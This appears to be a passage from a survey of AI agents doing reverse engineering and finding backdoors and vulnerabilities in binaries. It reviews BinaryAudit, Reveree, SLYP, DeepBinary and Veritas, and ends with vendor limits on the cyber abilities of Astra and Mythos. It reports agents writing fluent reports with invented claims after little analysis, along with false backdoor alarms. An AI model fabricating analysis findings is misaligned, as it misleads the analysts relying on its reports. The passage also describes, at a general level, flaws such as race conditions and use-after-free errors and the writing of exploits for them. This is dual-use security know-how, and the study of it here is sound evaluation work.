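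### Comparing agents with human analysts

Comparing models with human analysts is another way to check this explanation. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One, RPC, runs commands through a custom network protocol, and the other, Secrets, manages encrypted files. Both the people and the models could read the code but not run it. A grader checked each written report for understanding of seven points about the program, some of which involved security flaws.

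The study compared models with the ten people who earned the most points per minute on each program. By its statistical test, three models matched this group to within one point.

| | RPC, out of 7 | Secrets, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |

These models were also faster, taking about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people averaged 75 minutes on RPC and 47 on Secrets.

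Other models did much worse. Seventeen runs scored zero, and in 12 of them the agent made no more than two useful tool calls but still wrote a complete report with invented claims. A fluent report is therefore poor evidence that an agent has analysed the program, which is partly why it is hard to choose between several attempts.

Doria and colleagues tested how much the decompiler's output limited the models by changing one tool to return the original source code, which restored the names, types and program structure. Across all nine models, scores rose by 0.80 points on RPC and 0.58 on Secrets. The gain on RPC was statistically significant for models with publicly downloadable weights, but neither gain was significant for the leading commercial models as a group.

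The three best models understood the programs about equally well with or without the source code, but they read less when they had it. On Secrets, they looked at 33% of the functions with the source code and 73% without it. For strong models, names and other details from the source code seem to reduce reading more than they improve understanding. Weaker models may need these details to understand a program at all. This only partly supports Spence and colleagues' explanation, but it agrees with their finding that stripping hurts weaker models most.

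Doria and colleagues did not test restoring names alone, so their results can't separate the effect of names from that of types or structure. The best models were already close to full marks on RPC and had little room to improve. The source code of both programs was public before some of the models finished training, so the researchers can't rule out that a model recognised the programs, which is the problem SRE-Bench was built to avoid.

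The agents also worked differently from people. On RPC, 82% of the strongest agents' moves between functions were jumps to a distant part of the program, compared with 7% for the best people. People mostly followed calls from one function to the next, and about 86% of their function views were of functions they had already read, compared with 8% for the agents. People also renamed functions and left notes as they worked. The strongest agents had tools for this but never used them, and seem to have relied on the context window to hold everything they had read.

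Size becomes a problem when agents work this way. GPT-5.5 Pro matched the best people on these small programs, but the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 fully solved only 3.8% of SRE-Bench in the public setting. The model versions and tests differ in many ways, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the compressor experiment, where GPT-5.5 solved every version of the 1,100-line program but only three of eight versions of the full-sized one. SRE-Bench has no published human scores, so it isn't known how the best analysts would do on the larger programs.

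Doria and colleagues also checked how many real programs would fit in an agent's context window. They decompiled 4,000 Windows and Linux binaries and measured the length of the resulting code. A window of a million tokens was too small for the full decompiled code of 1.9% of Linux system binaries and 39.1% of Windows applications. Disassembled code was about twice as long, so fewer programs would fit in that form.

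## BinaryAudit: finding planted backdoors

BinaryAudit, which Grabowski and colleagues published in February 2026, tests whether agents can check a downloaded program for tampering without knowing if there is anything to find, unlike in SRE-Bench, where every task has something to find. Quesma, a company in Warsaw, built it with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They had in mind attacks like the one on the text editor Notepad++, in which state-sponsored attackers replaced legitimate binaries with infected ones.

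BinaryAudit uses four open-source servers with backdoors added by hand. Three are written in C: the web server lighttpd, the remote-login server Dropbear, and dnsmasq, which gives devices their network addresses and looks up domain names. The fourth, Sozu, is written in Rust and spreads traffic across several machines.

The agent received a stripped binary and free tools, including Ghidra and Radare2, another disassembler and decompiler. It had to decide whether the program contained a backdoor and, if so, give the address of the function containing it. These programs often have hundreds or thousands of functions, so a lucky guess is unlikely. In some tasks the agent received three binaries and only had to say which ones had backdoors. These tasks were no easier, though Grabowski and colleagues had expected them to be.

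### Scores at launch and since

When BinaryAudit launched, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 49% of the detection tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. In November 2026, the project's leaderboard, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, listed 26 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched the top score of 49%, but no model had beaten it.

Today's models would probably do much better on BinaryAudit. The newest models on its leaderboard seem to be versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and the later GPT-6 Astra far outscored older models on SRE-Bench.

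The scores also depend heavily on how much reasoning a model is allowed. GPT-5.2-Codex found 9% of the backdoors at its default setting and 46% at its highest. GPT-5.4 went from 2% to 18%. Some of GPT-5.4's failures may have had little to do with backdoors. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4-xhigh* shows that even at the highest setting, the model failed a third of its attempts at two tasks that only required operating Ghidra.

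Quesma's pages on individual models, including *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* and *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.5*, give results for each of the 33 tasks. Nineteen tasks contain backdoors or similar sabotage, eight use clean programs, and six only check whether the agent can operate the tools. Each model usually had three attempts per task. The table groups the results by program.

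| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex, highest setting | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dnsmasq (8 tasks) | 63% | 88% | 79% | 58% |
| lighttpd (2 tasks) | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Dropbear (3 tasks) | 44% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Choosing among three binaries (6 tasks) | 44% | 39% | 39% | 33% |
| All detection tasks (19) | 49% | 49% | 46% | 37% |
| False alarms on clean programs (8 tasks) | 25% | 17% | 0% | 25% |

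Eight of the 19 detection tasks use dnsmasq, so a model's score depends heavily on that one program. The Dropbear tasks were much harder, possibly because, judging by their names, they involve a broken login check. A backdoor that runs commands usually has to call the operating system, and that call can reveal it, whereas a login check that accepts the wrong password needs no suspicious call.

Opus 4.6 did best on Dropbear, but it also reported backdoors in 83% of its attempts on clean copies of the program. Some of its success may therefore come from a tendency to flag the login code whether or not it has a backdoor.

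Both Claude models scored zero on a task with three versions of lighttpd, but they apparently never examined the files, because their attempts ended within a minute and cost nothing. Without that task, Opus 4.6 would score 52%.

### One backdoor found, another explained away

Grabowski and colleagues describe two runs in detail. In the first, Opus 4.5 had to examine lighttpd, which came with 26 shared libraries. One library contained a backdoor that ran any command placed in an undocumented field of a web request and sent back the result.

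The model began by searching the text strings for suspicious words and found nothing. It then looked at which external functions each library used, and noticed that one library could run operating-system commands. A web server can have good reasons to do this, so the model looked for the code that made the call. It decompiled that code, saw that the command came from the web request, and checked that the main program used the function. The run took less than five minutes.

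The function's name, which had survived in the library, helped the model by indicating that the function checked a "debug header". The model immediately found this suspicious, but an attacker could have chosen a less revealing name. The run was also better than Opus 4.5's usual work on lighttpd, since the model failed every attempt at the two leaderboard tasks that asked for the location of a backdoor in that server.

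In the second run, Opus 4.6 examined dnsmasq. Devices ask dnsmasq for a network address by sending it a message with numbered options. Grabowski and colleagues had added seven lines of code that ran the contents of one made-up option as a command, so anyone who could send such a message could control the server.

Opus 4.6 found the function containing the backdoor and noted that it ran a command. But it attributed the command to a legitimate dnsmasq feature that runs scripts when the program hands out addresses. It never checked where the command came from, and it moved on to other functions without returning to this one.

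The model drew an innocent explanation from its knowledge of dnsmasq and accepted it without testing it. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues studied three agents on 24 reverse-engineering puzzles and list four common weaknesses: "training bias", too much trust in observations, limited context and sticking to a plan for too long. The dnsmasq run seems to be a case of training bias. But Opus 4.6 succeeded in two of three attempts at the basic dnsmasq task, which is probably the one described here, and the other three models in the table succeeded every time.

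Other agents failed earlier because they decompiled functions more or less at random, or filled their context windows with the code of harmless libraries while the backdoor was elsewhere in the program.

### What a 28% false positive rate means

In the launch results, models reported backdoors or other problems in clean programs 28% of the time. For example, Gemini 3 Pro wrongly reported that one server would run text from a cache setting as a command. The source code checks that the setting is a number and never runs it. The model's report also contained several invented details.

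A rate of 28% might seem tolerable in a test where many of the programs have backdoors. It would be useless for screening ordinary software, where almost none do. Suppose that 1 program in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that an agent detects 49% of backdoors and flags 28% of clean programs. Scanning 10,000 programs would then give:

- True finds: 1 × 0.49 = 0.49
- False alarms: 9,999 × 0.28 ≈ 2,800

Only about one alarm in 5,700 would be real. If an analyst needed an hour to dismiss each false alarm, checking them all would take about a year and a half of full-time work, and there would be a roughly even chance that the one backdoor was not among the alarms.

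Grabowski and colleagues say that practical malware detection needs a false positive rate below 0.001%. At 0.001%, the same 10,000 scans would produce 9,999 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.1 false alarms. About 83% of alarms would be real, but the agent would still miss half of the backdoors.

These figures combine rates from different places for illustration. The 49% is for Opus 4.6, the 28% is for all the models tested at launch, and the 1 in 10,000 is an assumption. Using Opus 4.6's own false positive rate from the table, 25%, would give about 2,500 false alarms.

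The assumption about how common backdoors are matters most. If an analyst scanned only files that were already suspicious, and 1 in 10 had a backdoor, 10,000 scans would give 490 true finds and 2,520 false alarms. About one alarm in six would be real, which could be good enough for deciding what to examine first.

GPT-5.2-Codex raised no false alarms at its highest setting, but it made only 24 attempts on clean programs. Even if those attempts were independent, a true false-alarm rate as high as 12% would produce this result about one time in 20. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take around 300,000 clean scans with no false alarms. The attempts also covered only eight files, and errors can repeat on the same file. Opus 4.6 flagged one clean copy of Dropbear every time, so asking it again would not have helped. Running the program to confirm a finding, as the system SLYP does, is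 a better check than repeating the scan.

BinaryAudit's overall ranking combines false alarms and misses into one score, which can hide how often a model makes each error. An agent that could operate the tools but called every program clean would pass 14 of the 33 tasks, or 42%, slightly more than the 41% that GPT-5.4 passed at its highest setting. For this reason, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports the two error rates separately. In its own test of vulnerability detection, none of 12 models kept both below 10%.

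Newer models still raised false alarms in the spring of 2026. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% across its products using Claude Mythos, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber. The rate fell as the company adapted the model to the software being searched. If this means that 30% of the reports were wrong, then most were right, which is a far better result than flagging 28% of clean programs. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, had a less favourable experience. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, another issue the project considered insignificant, and several that weren't real.

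### Where the analysis breaks down

*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scored the intermediate steps of each analysis, because a pass or fail doesn't show which part went wrong. It used 88 challenges from security competitions, in which the agent has to work out how to obtain a secret text, called a flag, hidden in a program. Twenty-seven came from picoCTF, a competition designed for high-school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. Nine Claude and GPT-5 models attempted the challenges with the same agent software.

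Reveree divides the work into eight stages. Fixed rules check the mechanical stages, such as whether the agent built a program to compute the answer. A language model judges whether the agent understood the code. This judge isn't given the outcome of the run, and it must quote evidence for every stage it credits. One of the researchers, who had eight years of reverse-engineering experience, checked 15 runs and agreed with the judge on 53 of 60 decisions about understanding. In six of the seven disagreements, the judge was too strict.

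On NYU-CTF, successful and failed runs reached the stages at these rates:

| Stage | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of file and its protections | 100% | 99% |
| Disassemble or decompile it | 64% | 82% |
| Understand the relevant branches | 54% | 54% |
| Recognise the main algorithm | 76% | 46% |
| Name the algorithm | 44% | 21% |
| State what a correct input must satisfy | 49% | 19% |
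| Build a solver | 81% | 54% |
| Produce the flag | 100% | 0% |

In failed runs, models were as likely as in successful ones to work out the program's branches, but much less likely to recognise what the code was computing. The dnsmasq run fits this pattern, since Opus 4.6 reached the right function and read the important call but didn't work out what input controlled it.

Some of the gap must come from the challenges themselves, since harder programs are harder to both understand and solve. Only about half of the successful runs stated what a correct input had to satisfy, so understanding wasn't always necessary, or at least wasn't always visible to the judge.

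Opus 4.7 solved the most challenges under the standard prompt, 62%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex solved the fewest, 45%, even though it covered the most stages on average. It used the tools well but often stopped before it had a flag. Across all models, successful runs tended to move from reading the program to writing a solver, while failed runs repeated commands and reanalysed the same code. On NYU-CTF, GPT-5 restarted its analysis of the whole program about ten times per run, compared with 1.4 times for Opus 4.7.

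Half of the 852 failed runs ended because the agent had used up its budget, and a quarter because it gave up. Benkraouda and colleagues therefore raised the limit from $3 to $5 per challenge, which turned 14% of Opus 4.7's failures and 10% of GPT-5's into successes. They also told Codex to persist, and it then succeeded in between 10% and 15% of the runs in which it had given up. They conclude that the agents mostly lacked competence, not resources.

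This conclusion may be too strong. Five dollars is a small budget compared with the unconstrained SRE-Bench runs, which averaged about $34 per attempt. More reasoning also helped a great deal on BinaryAudit and SRE-Bench, but in Reveree, Opus 4.7 fell from 52% to 45% on a subset of NYU-CTF as its reasoning effort rose. The spending limit could explain this, because an agent that reasons longer at each step can afford fewer steps. However, each configuration had only one attempt per challenge, so some of the rescued runs might have succeeded on a second try without extra money.

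Reveree can't show why agents raise false alarms, because every challenge contains a flag.

### Easy backdoors in familiar programs

Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide their backdoors, and they think a skilled human analyst could spot them relatively easily, though they did not measure how well people do on the same tasks. A real attacker would have more reason to disguise a backdoor as a normal feature or a programming mistake, so detection rates on real attacks could be lower.

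The four servers' source code is also public, so a model may have been trained on it. Spence and colleagues avoided this problem by writing new programs. Training on the original code could help a model detect a function that doesn't belong, though it seems to have misled the model in the dnsmasq run. BinaryAudit's tasks are public too, so future models may have been trained on the answers.

Reveree gives some idea of how much models remember. When Benkraouda and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 only the descriptions of the picoCTF challenges, without the programs, it reproduced two of the 27 flags exactly. No model reproduced a complete NYU-CTF flag. When the researchers renamed the NYU-CTF challenges, GPT-5 failed 30% of those it had previously solved, and Opus 4.7 failed about 8%. But they retested only those solved challenges, so some of these failures could be ordinary variation between runs.

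BinaryAudit also provides little evidence about programs in some languages. Ghidra and Radare2 handle C well but have trouble with Rust, and they failed completely on Go programs. Grabowski and colleagues tried the Go web server Caddy, a 50 MB file. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load it and still returned incorrect data, while the commercial tool IDA Pro took five minutes and produced usable code. The full task list, Harbor's *binary-audit*, has 46 tasks, including six for Caddy. The leaderboard excludes those six so that tool failures don't lower the models' scores, but an analyst who relies on the same free tools would still face those failures.

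## SLYP: finding unknown flaws in Windows components

BinaryAudit scored an agent's written answer, so the agent never had to show that a backdoor worked. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on Windows COM Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) describes a stricter system, SLYP, in which an agent first proposes a flaw from decompiled code. The agent then has to write a program that triggers the flaw on a running copy of Windows, and the claim counts as confirmed only if a debugger records the crash.

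A team at the University of Illinois built SLYP for Windows services that use the Component Object Model (COM), Microsoft's standard way for one program to call functions in another. Many of these services have more privileges than the users who call them. A memory error in one can therefore give those privileges to an ordinary user, or to malware running under that user's account.

### Two requests and one block of memory

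SLYP looks for race conditions, flaws that appear only when requests overlap in time. Suppose a service keeps a document's settings in a block of memory. When new settings arrive, it frees the old block, reserves a new one and copies the settings into it. This works if requests come one at a time. If two overlap, both may free the old block (a double free), or one may free the new block while the other is still writing to it (a use-after-free). Both errors corrupt memory, which an attacker can sometimes exploit to run code.

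The usual fix is a lock, which makes the second request wait until the first has finished. A missing lock is harder to spot than the missing length check in the first section's example, because an analyst has to find every function that uses the block and work out whether they can run at the same time. Fuzzing, which automatically tests a program with large numbers of random inputs, rarely exposes these flaws because they appear only when the requests overlap at a particular moment.

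### Finding the flaws

Lee and colleagues tested SLYP on 20 components from ten Windows services. The components have 379 entry functions, which other programs can call, and 64 of these were vulnerable. The systems they compared it with included Codex and Claude Code, with basic tools for reading a binary, and COMRace, a conventional static analyser. The original COMRace was not readily available, so the researchers rebuilt and extended it.

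| System | Found, out of 64 | False positives | Share of reports that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP, GPT-5.4 | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| SLYP, Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 | 4 | 6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 61 | 5 | 8% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 17 | 26% |
| Rebuilt COMRace | 35 at most | 147 to 216 | Over 80% |

The last column is not comparable with BinaryAudit's false positive rate, which is the share of sound functions that were flagged. Here, Claude Code flagged about 5% of the 315 sound functions and SLYP with GPT-5.4 flagged 0.6%. Most of Claude Code's reports were still right, but only because about one function in six was vulnerable.

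A language model can find flaws that the conventional analyser misses. In one component, all eight vulnerable functions used memory that the whole program shares. The analyser missed them because it follows only memory that belongs to a particular object. SLYP found them with five of the six models tested, even though nobody had written a rule for that kind of memory.

With the same model, SLYP did slightly better than Codex, finding three more vulnerable functions and raising three fewer false alarms, but it took 35 minutes per component, compared with about four for Codex.

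### From suspicion to crash

A flaw that an agent has found only by reading decompiled code may not be real. The agent may have misunderstood how the code behaves, or a check elsewhere may make the dangerous situation impossible. Zheng and colleagues, who built the Veritas system, treat every such claim as a hypothesis until a run of the program shows that all the necessary conditions can hold at once.

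For this second step, Lee and colleagues divided the known flaws into 40 cases. For each case, the agent received a report naming the vulnerable functions, wrote a test program, and revised it in response to errors and debugger output. SLYP confirmed 23 cases with GPT-5.4 and 27 with Opus 4.6. Codex and Claude Code confirmed none in their default setup.

That zero is a poor measure of the two agents' abilities, because they had no way to run a test program against the service and lacked information needed to contact it. When the researchers gave them SLYP's full set of tools, Codex confirmed 22 cases and Claude Code confirmed 26, in each case one fewer than SLYP confirmed with the same model.

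An unconfirmed report can still be correct. SLYP's best configuration failed to confirm 13 of the 40 cases, all of which were real flaws. Suppose an analyst starts with the 64 correct and 4 false reports from SLYP with Opus 4.6, and the second step confirms 67.5% of the correct ones and none of the false ones. About 21 correct reports would remain unconfirmed alongside the 4 false ones, so discarding everything unconfirmed would lose about five real flaws for each false alarm removed. This calculation is rough because the 67.5% refers to cases rather than functions.

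More attempts help. The four best combinations of agent and model together confirmed 34 of the 40 cases.

A crash shows that something is wrong, but it can also mislead, because the agent may have triggered a different flaw from the one it describes. Every case in SLYP's test was real, so the test could not measure how often this happens. The same group examined the problem with a later benchmark, DeepBinary, in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They had seven models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and reran every reported crash on fresh virtual machines. A language model then judged whether the agent's explanation fitted the evidence.

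To test this judge, the researchers paired 30 real crashes with deliberately wrong explanations, and the judge rejected all 30. The judge was GPT-6 Sol, which was also the most successful model at finding flaws, but Claude Opus 5 gave nearly identical verdicts. An agent's own mistakes might be harder to catch than the errors the researchers introduced.

The seven models submitted 334 reports, and Kim and colleagues rejected 58, nearly all because nobody could reproduce a crash. In 33 of the rejected reports, a required file was missing or the test program would not build, so some of the underlying flaws may have been real. Crashes can also depend on timing. The researchers accepted 248 unique flaws, but for 62 of them the test program crashed Windows in only some of four attempts, so a single failed run is weak evidence against a reported flaw.

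A crash does not prove that an attacker could do anything worse than crash the machine. The judge put 70 of the 248 flaws in the lowest category, for flaws that can only cause a crash. It classed 64 as potentially allowing an attacker to run code or gain privileges, and the other 114 as information leaks.

### Tools and models

Lee and colleagues removed SLYP's specialised tools, or added them to the general agents, to see how much each part contributed.

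| Setup | Found with GPT-5.4 | Found with Opus 4.6 | Confirmed, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLYP, all tools | 64 | 64 | 23 and 27 |
| Codex or Claude Code, all tools | 64 | 62 | 22 and 26 |
| SLYP, basic tools | 62 | 59 | 1 to 2 |
| Codex or Claude Code, basic tools | 61 | 49 | 0 |

The tools helped Claude Code find 13 more vulnerable functions, but they helped Codex only slightly. Lee and colleagues think the tools helped mainly by making it easier to trace which function calls which, since COM programs often make calls through tables of addresses whose meaning is not clear from the decompiled code.

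Confirmation depended far more on the tools. Adding only a way to run test programs and see the results raised the number of confirmed cases from almost none to between 11 and 14. The remaining tools roughly doubled that number. SLYP's own software, which manages the agent's notes and checks that it has covered every function, made little difference for the strongest models once they had the same tools.

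The choice of model also mattered more for confirming flaws than for finding them. With SLYP's full tools, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model still found 42 of the 64 vulnerable functions, with seven false positives, but confirmed only five cases. Recognising a suspicious pattern seems to be much easier for a weak model than writing a program that proves the flaw is real.

These results come from a narrow search, in which SLYP's agent started with the functions to examine and the kind of flaw to look for. In DeepBinary, the agent received only the target's name and version, and the gap between models was very large.

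| Model | Unique flaws found in the Windows kernel |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 |

All seven models had the same disassembler and debugger. Sol and Luna both ran in Codex, so the agent software can't explain the difference between them. Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per target, so the exact counts are uncertain. But when they repeated Sol's runs in a separate experiment, the totals varied by at most 21% of their average.

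The weaker models often read the right code without seeing the problem. Of the 110 findings that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later, 77 were in functions that another model had read by the same point in its budget without ever reporting a flaw there. GLM 5.3 found one flaw in a function that all six other models had read early in their searches. Across all the searches, the number of functions a model read had almost no correlation with the number of flaws it found.

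Tools still mattered in this open search. With two-thirds of the budget used in the main comparison, Sol found an average of 70 flaws per set of 12 searches with Ghidra and 23 without a disassembler's tools. So good tools seem necessary for both kinds of search, but they make up for a weaker model much less when nobody tells the agent where to look.

### Thirty-nine flaws reported to Microsoft

Lee and colleagues reported 39 zero-days to Microsoft, 31 in Windows services and eight in the kernel. The reports earned $203,000 in bounties and led to 23 CVE identifiers, which a public catalogue assigns to known flaws. Twenty-four of the 39 flaws are in the benchmark's components, so the other 15 came from searches elsewhere.

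There are fewer identifiers than flaws partly because Microsoft does not give every confirmed flaw its own identifier. Of the 24 flaws in the benchmark, 16 have one. Two shared a fix with another flaw but earned separate bounties. Microsoft confirmed and paid for the other six, but the paper lists no identifiers for them.

Public records of one of the flaws, CVE-2025-55690, support the account. MITRE's *Windows PrintWorkflowUserSvc Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft assigned the identifier and published the record in October 2025. *CVE-2025-55690 Detail*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as a use-after-free that lets an authorised user gain higher privileges on the machine.

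This is better evidence of SLYP's practical value than the benchmark, because Microsoft had its own reasons to check the claims before paying. The eight kernel flaws also show that the approach isn't limited to COM. To search the kernel, the researchers changed the agent's instructions but kept the same tools for reading and debugging binaries. The totals don't show how many components SLYP searched without success, or how much work people did before each report went to Microsoft.

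Microsoft has adopted a similar procedure for its own code. Its *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes more than 100 specialised agents that look for flaws, debate them and then try to prove them.

### Behind the perfect score

SLYP's 64 out of 64 is an optimistic figure, because each agent searched every component three times and Lee and colleagues counted only its best run on each one. They treated all the agents alike, so the ranking is reasonably fair. But, as with SRE-Bench's four attempts, a user would have no answer key for picking the best run.

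Counting only the best of three runs for each component can raise a score substantially. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system has an 80% chance of finding every flaw in a component in one run, and that runs are independent. Its chance of a perfect score on all 20 components is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. With the best of three runs, its chance on each component rises to 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, and its chance on all 20 rises to about 85%. A system that regularly misses flaws could therefore still score 64 out of 64.

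Another weakness is that the answer key may be incomplete. The researchers built it from flaws that SLYP, Codex and Claude Code suggested and people confirmed, and from flaws that other researchers reported. If all three agents and everyone else missed a flaw, the key lists the function containing it as sound, so "all 64" means all the known flaws.

Lee and colleagues checked this by scoring SLYP separately on the eight components whose flaws other researchers had found. Its average F1 across six models was 0.943 on these and 0.912 on all 20, so its score did not depend on its own findings being in the answer key. But the check can't reveal flaws that nobody has found.

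DeepBinary gives some idea of how many flaws SLYP's agents could have missed. Kim and colleagues compared the flaws their models found with 228 that Microsoft fixed in the same parts of Windows over the following nine months. The seven models together found only 58, about a quarter. An answer key built from the models' own findings would have left out the other 170. SLYP's agents probably missed a smaller share because their task was much narrower, but their benchmark has no similar list to check this against.

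Some of the answers may also have been in the models' training data. Lee and colleagues state that Microsoft released the patches for all their zero-days after the newest model's knowledge cutoff, August 2025. But STAR Labs' *Windows PrintWorkflowUserSvc* (2025), an entry in a security company's catalogue, lists one of the flaws under August 2025. This overlap is slight, and SLYP also found all 64 vulnerable functions with Opus 4.6, whose cutoff was in May. The flaws that other researchers had reported are a greater concern, because the statement about patch dates does not cover them.

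SLYP also had function names, which most closed software doesn't provide. Its tools got them from the debug symbols Microsoft publishes for Windows, which are files that match addresses to function names. In one case, the tools could not fully trace a call, but the model worked out what two functions did from their names and then identified the flaw correctly.

When Kim and colleagues tested Sol without such names, it found 44 flaws in the kernel, 37% fewer than its average with them. The whole drop was in the parts that handle files and disks, and they ran the test without names only once per target. By contrast, removing the names made almost no difference for GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench. The two tests used different models and tasks, so it is unclear why the effects differed. SLYP's results on Windows may not carry over to products whose makers publish no names.

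### Veritas: tracing the data first

Veritas, which Zheng and colleagues published in May 2026, works on stripped binaries. It found the multiplication error that Claude Code had missed in source code. SLYP lets a model choose what to read, but in Veritas a conventional program first traces data from outside input to memory operations that could go out of bounds. The model then sees only the functions that are on one of these paths or needed to understand it, about five on average.

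Following function calls alone would not give the model the right code. For example, one function may store a limit in a shared record and another may read it later, though neither calls the other. When Zheng and colleagues tried to cover all 20 flaws in their benchmark by following calls, they needed an average of 409 functions per flaw, but the steps connected correctly for only six flaws.

The model reads each path one function at a time. It normally works from decompiled code, but at the start and end of the path it also receives a lower-level version that shows memory operations more precisely. If it suspects a flaw, three other agents plan a test, run it under a debugger, and look for more evidence if the result is unclear. The agents must show that the program fails in the way the model described. A memory checker can detect an invalid memory access even if the program does not crash.

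Veritas found 18 of the 20 flaws, which came from ten open-source projects. Claude Code found seven with the source code and five with the stripped binaries and the same binary-analysis tools. In SLYP's test, general agents with good tools did almost as well as SLYP, but that did not happen here. The tracing step seems to explain much of the difference, because without it Claude Code had to find the relevant paths itself. The model may also have contributed, since Veritas used GPT-5.4 and Claude Code used Opus 4.6. However, Codex with GPT-5.4 found only five flaws with the source code.

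Before the final tests, Veritas had produced 3,967 suspected flaws, many more than the 20 in the benchmark, though some were duplicates. Zheng and colleagues put 957 of them through the confirmation step. They tested all 623 from seven of the programs and found no false positives. In a sample of 334 from the other programs, they found two. If the sample is typical, about 20 of the other programs' 3,344 suspected flaws would be false positives, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only two errors.

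Confirmation cost $1.79 and took about four and a half minutes per suspected flaw, compared with $0.30 and half a minute for the model's first analysis. Testing all 3,967 suspected flaws would have cost about $7,100 and taken around 300 hours if run one after another.

The benchmark favours Veritas in some ways. It contains only out-of-bounds errors, and the researchers chose programs in which the path from input to flaw was still recoverable after compilation. They also compiled the programs without optimisation, which commercial products normally use. Veritas depends on a conventional tool to recover these paths, so optimisation could make it less effective even if the language model handles optimised code well. Veritas has found one flaw in a commercial product, a previously unknown out-of-bounds read in Apple's macOS that now has a CVE identifier.

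## GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos: who may use these abilities

When SLYP succeeds, it names the faulty functions and produces a program that triggers the fault. This output can help a vendor write a repair or an attacker start building an attack. Most security work has this *dual use*, so a company that sells access to a capable model has to decide who may use it for what. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives dual use as the reason the company's public models "block most cyber work".

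OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their strongest models to the public with limits on security work, and relax those limits for customers they have vetted. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools.

### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI rates its models' dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, below the "Critical" threshold. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 because the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. With its safeguards off, Astra could use unknown flaws to run its own code in browsers hardened against attack. It could also write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to gain higher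 privileges on hardened operating systems.

OpenAI then released Astra to the public with restrictions. At launch, customers could use it to review code for flaws and write patches, but it refused more advanced tasks, such as writing a proof of concept. That refusal would block the step in which SLYP confirms a flaw, so a defender using the public version could get a list of suspected flaws but would have to confirm them some other way.

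OpenAI planned to relax these limits for defenders "in the coming weeks" through a programme called Daybreak. The wider access would include checking vulnerabilities and proofs of concept, analysing malware, and writing rules that detect attacks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the Daybreak programme's two tiers. Its terms date from August and cover the GPT-5.6 models, not Astra. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and supports vulnerability discovery, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained for security work, including finding zero-days and developing exploits. Both tiers require identity checks and monitoring, and individual users need a hardware security key.

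The difference between the tiers is larger than it looks. OpenAI restricts Sol in two ways: separate filters screen requests, and the model itself has learned to refuse some of them. Blue removes the filters but leaves the model's own refusals in place. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
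|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

So Blue treats these requests almost the same way as the public version does. The test doesn't show how often Blue refuses the ordinary defensive work, such as malware analysis, that most of its users would want.

OpenAI seems to have continued the specialised line since then, because a benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* includes a model called GPT-6 Cyber.

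### One model, released as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic first sold one model under two names in June 2026. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Fable as the public version, which passed risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of defenders through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic admitted that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, many of whom never ask about security, so the rate for security professionals was probably much higher.

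The US government soon restricted the models further. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reported that roughly 100 security leaders had asked the government to reverse a ban on Fable 5. They argued that the ban deprived defenders of a tool while GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, took its place. Mythos 5 also became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

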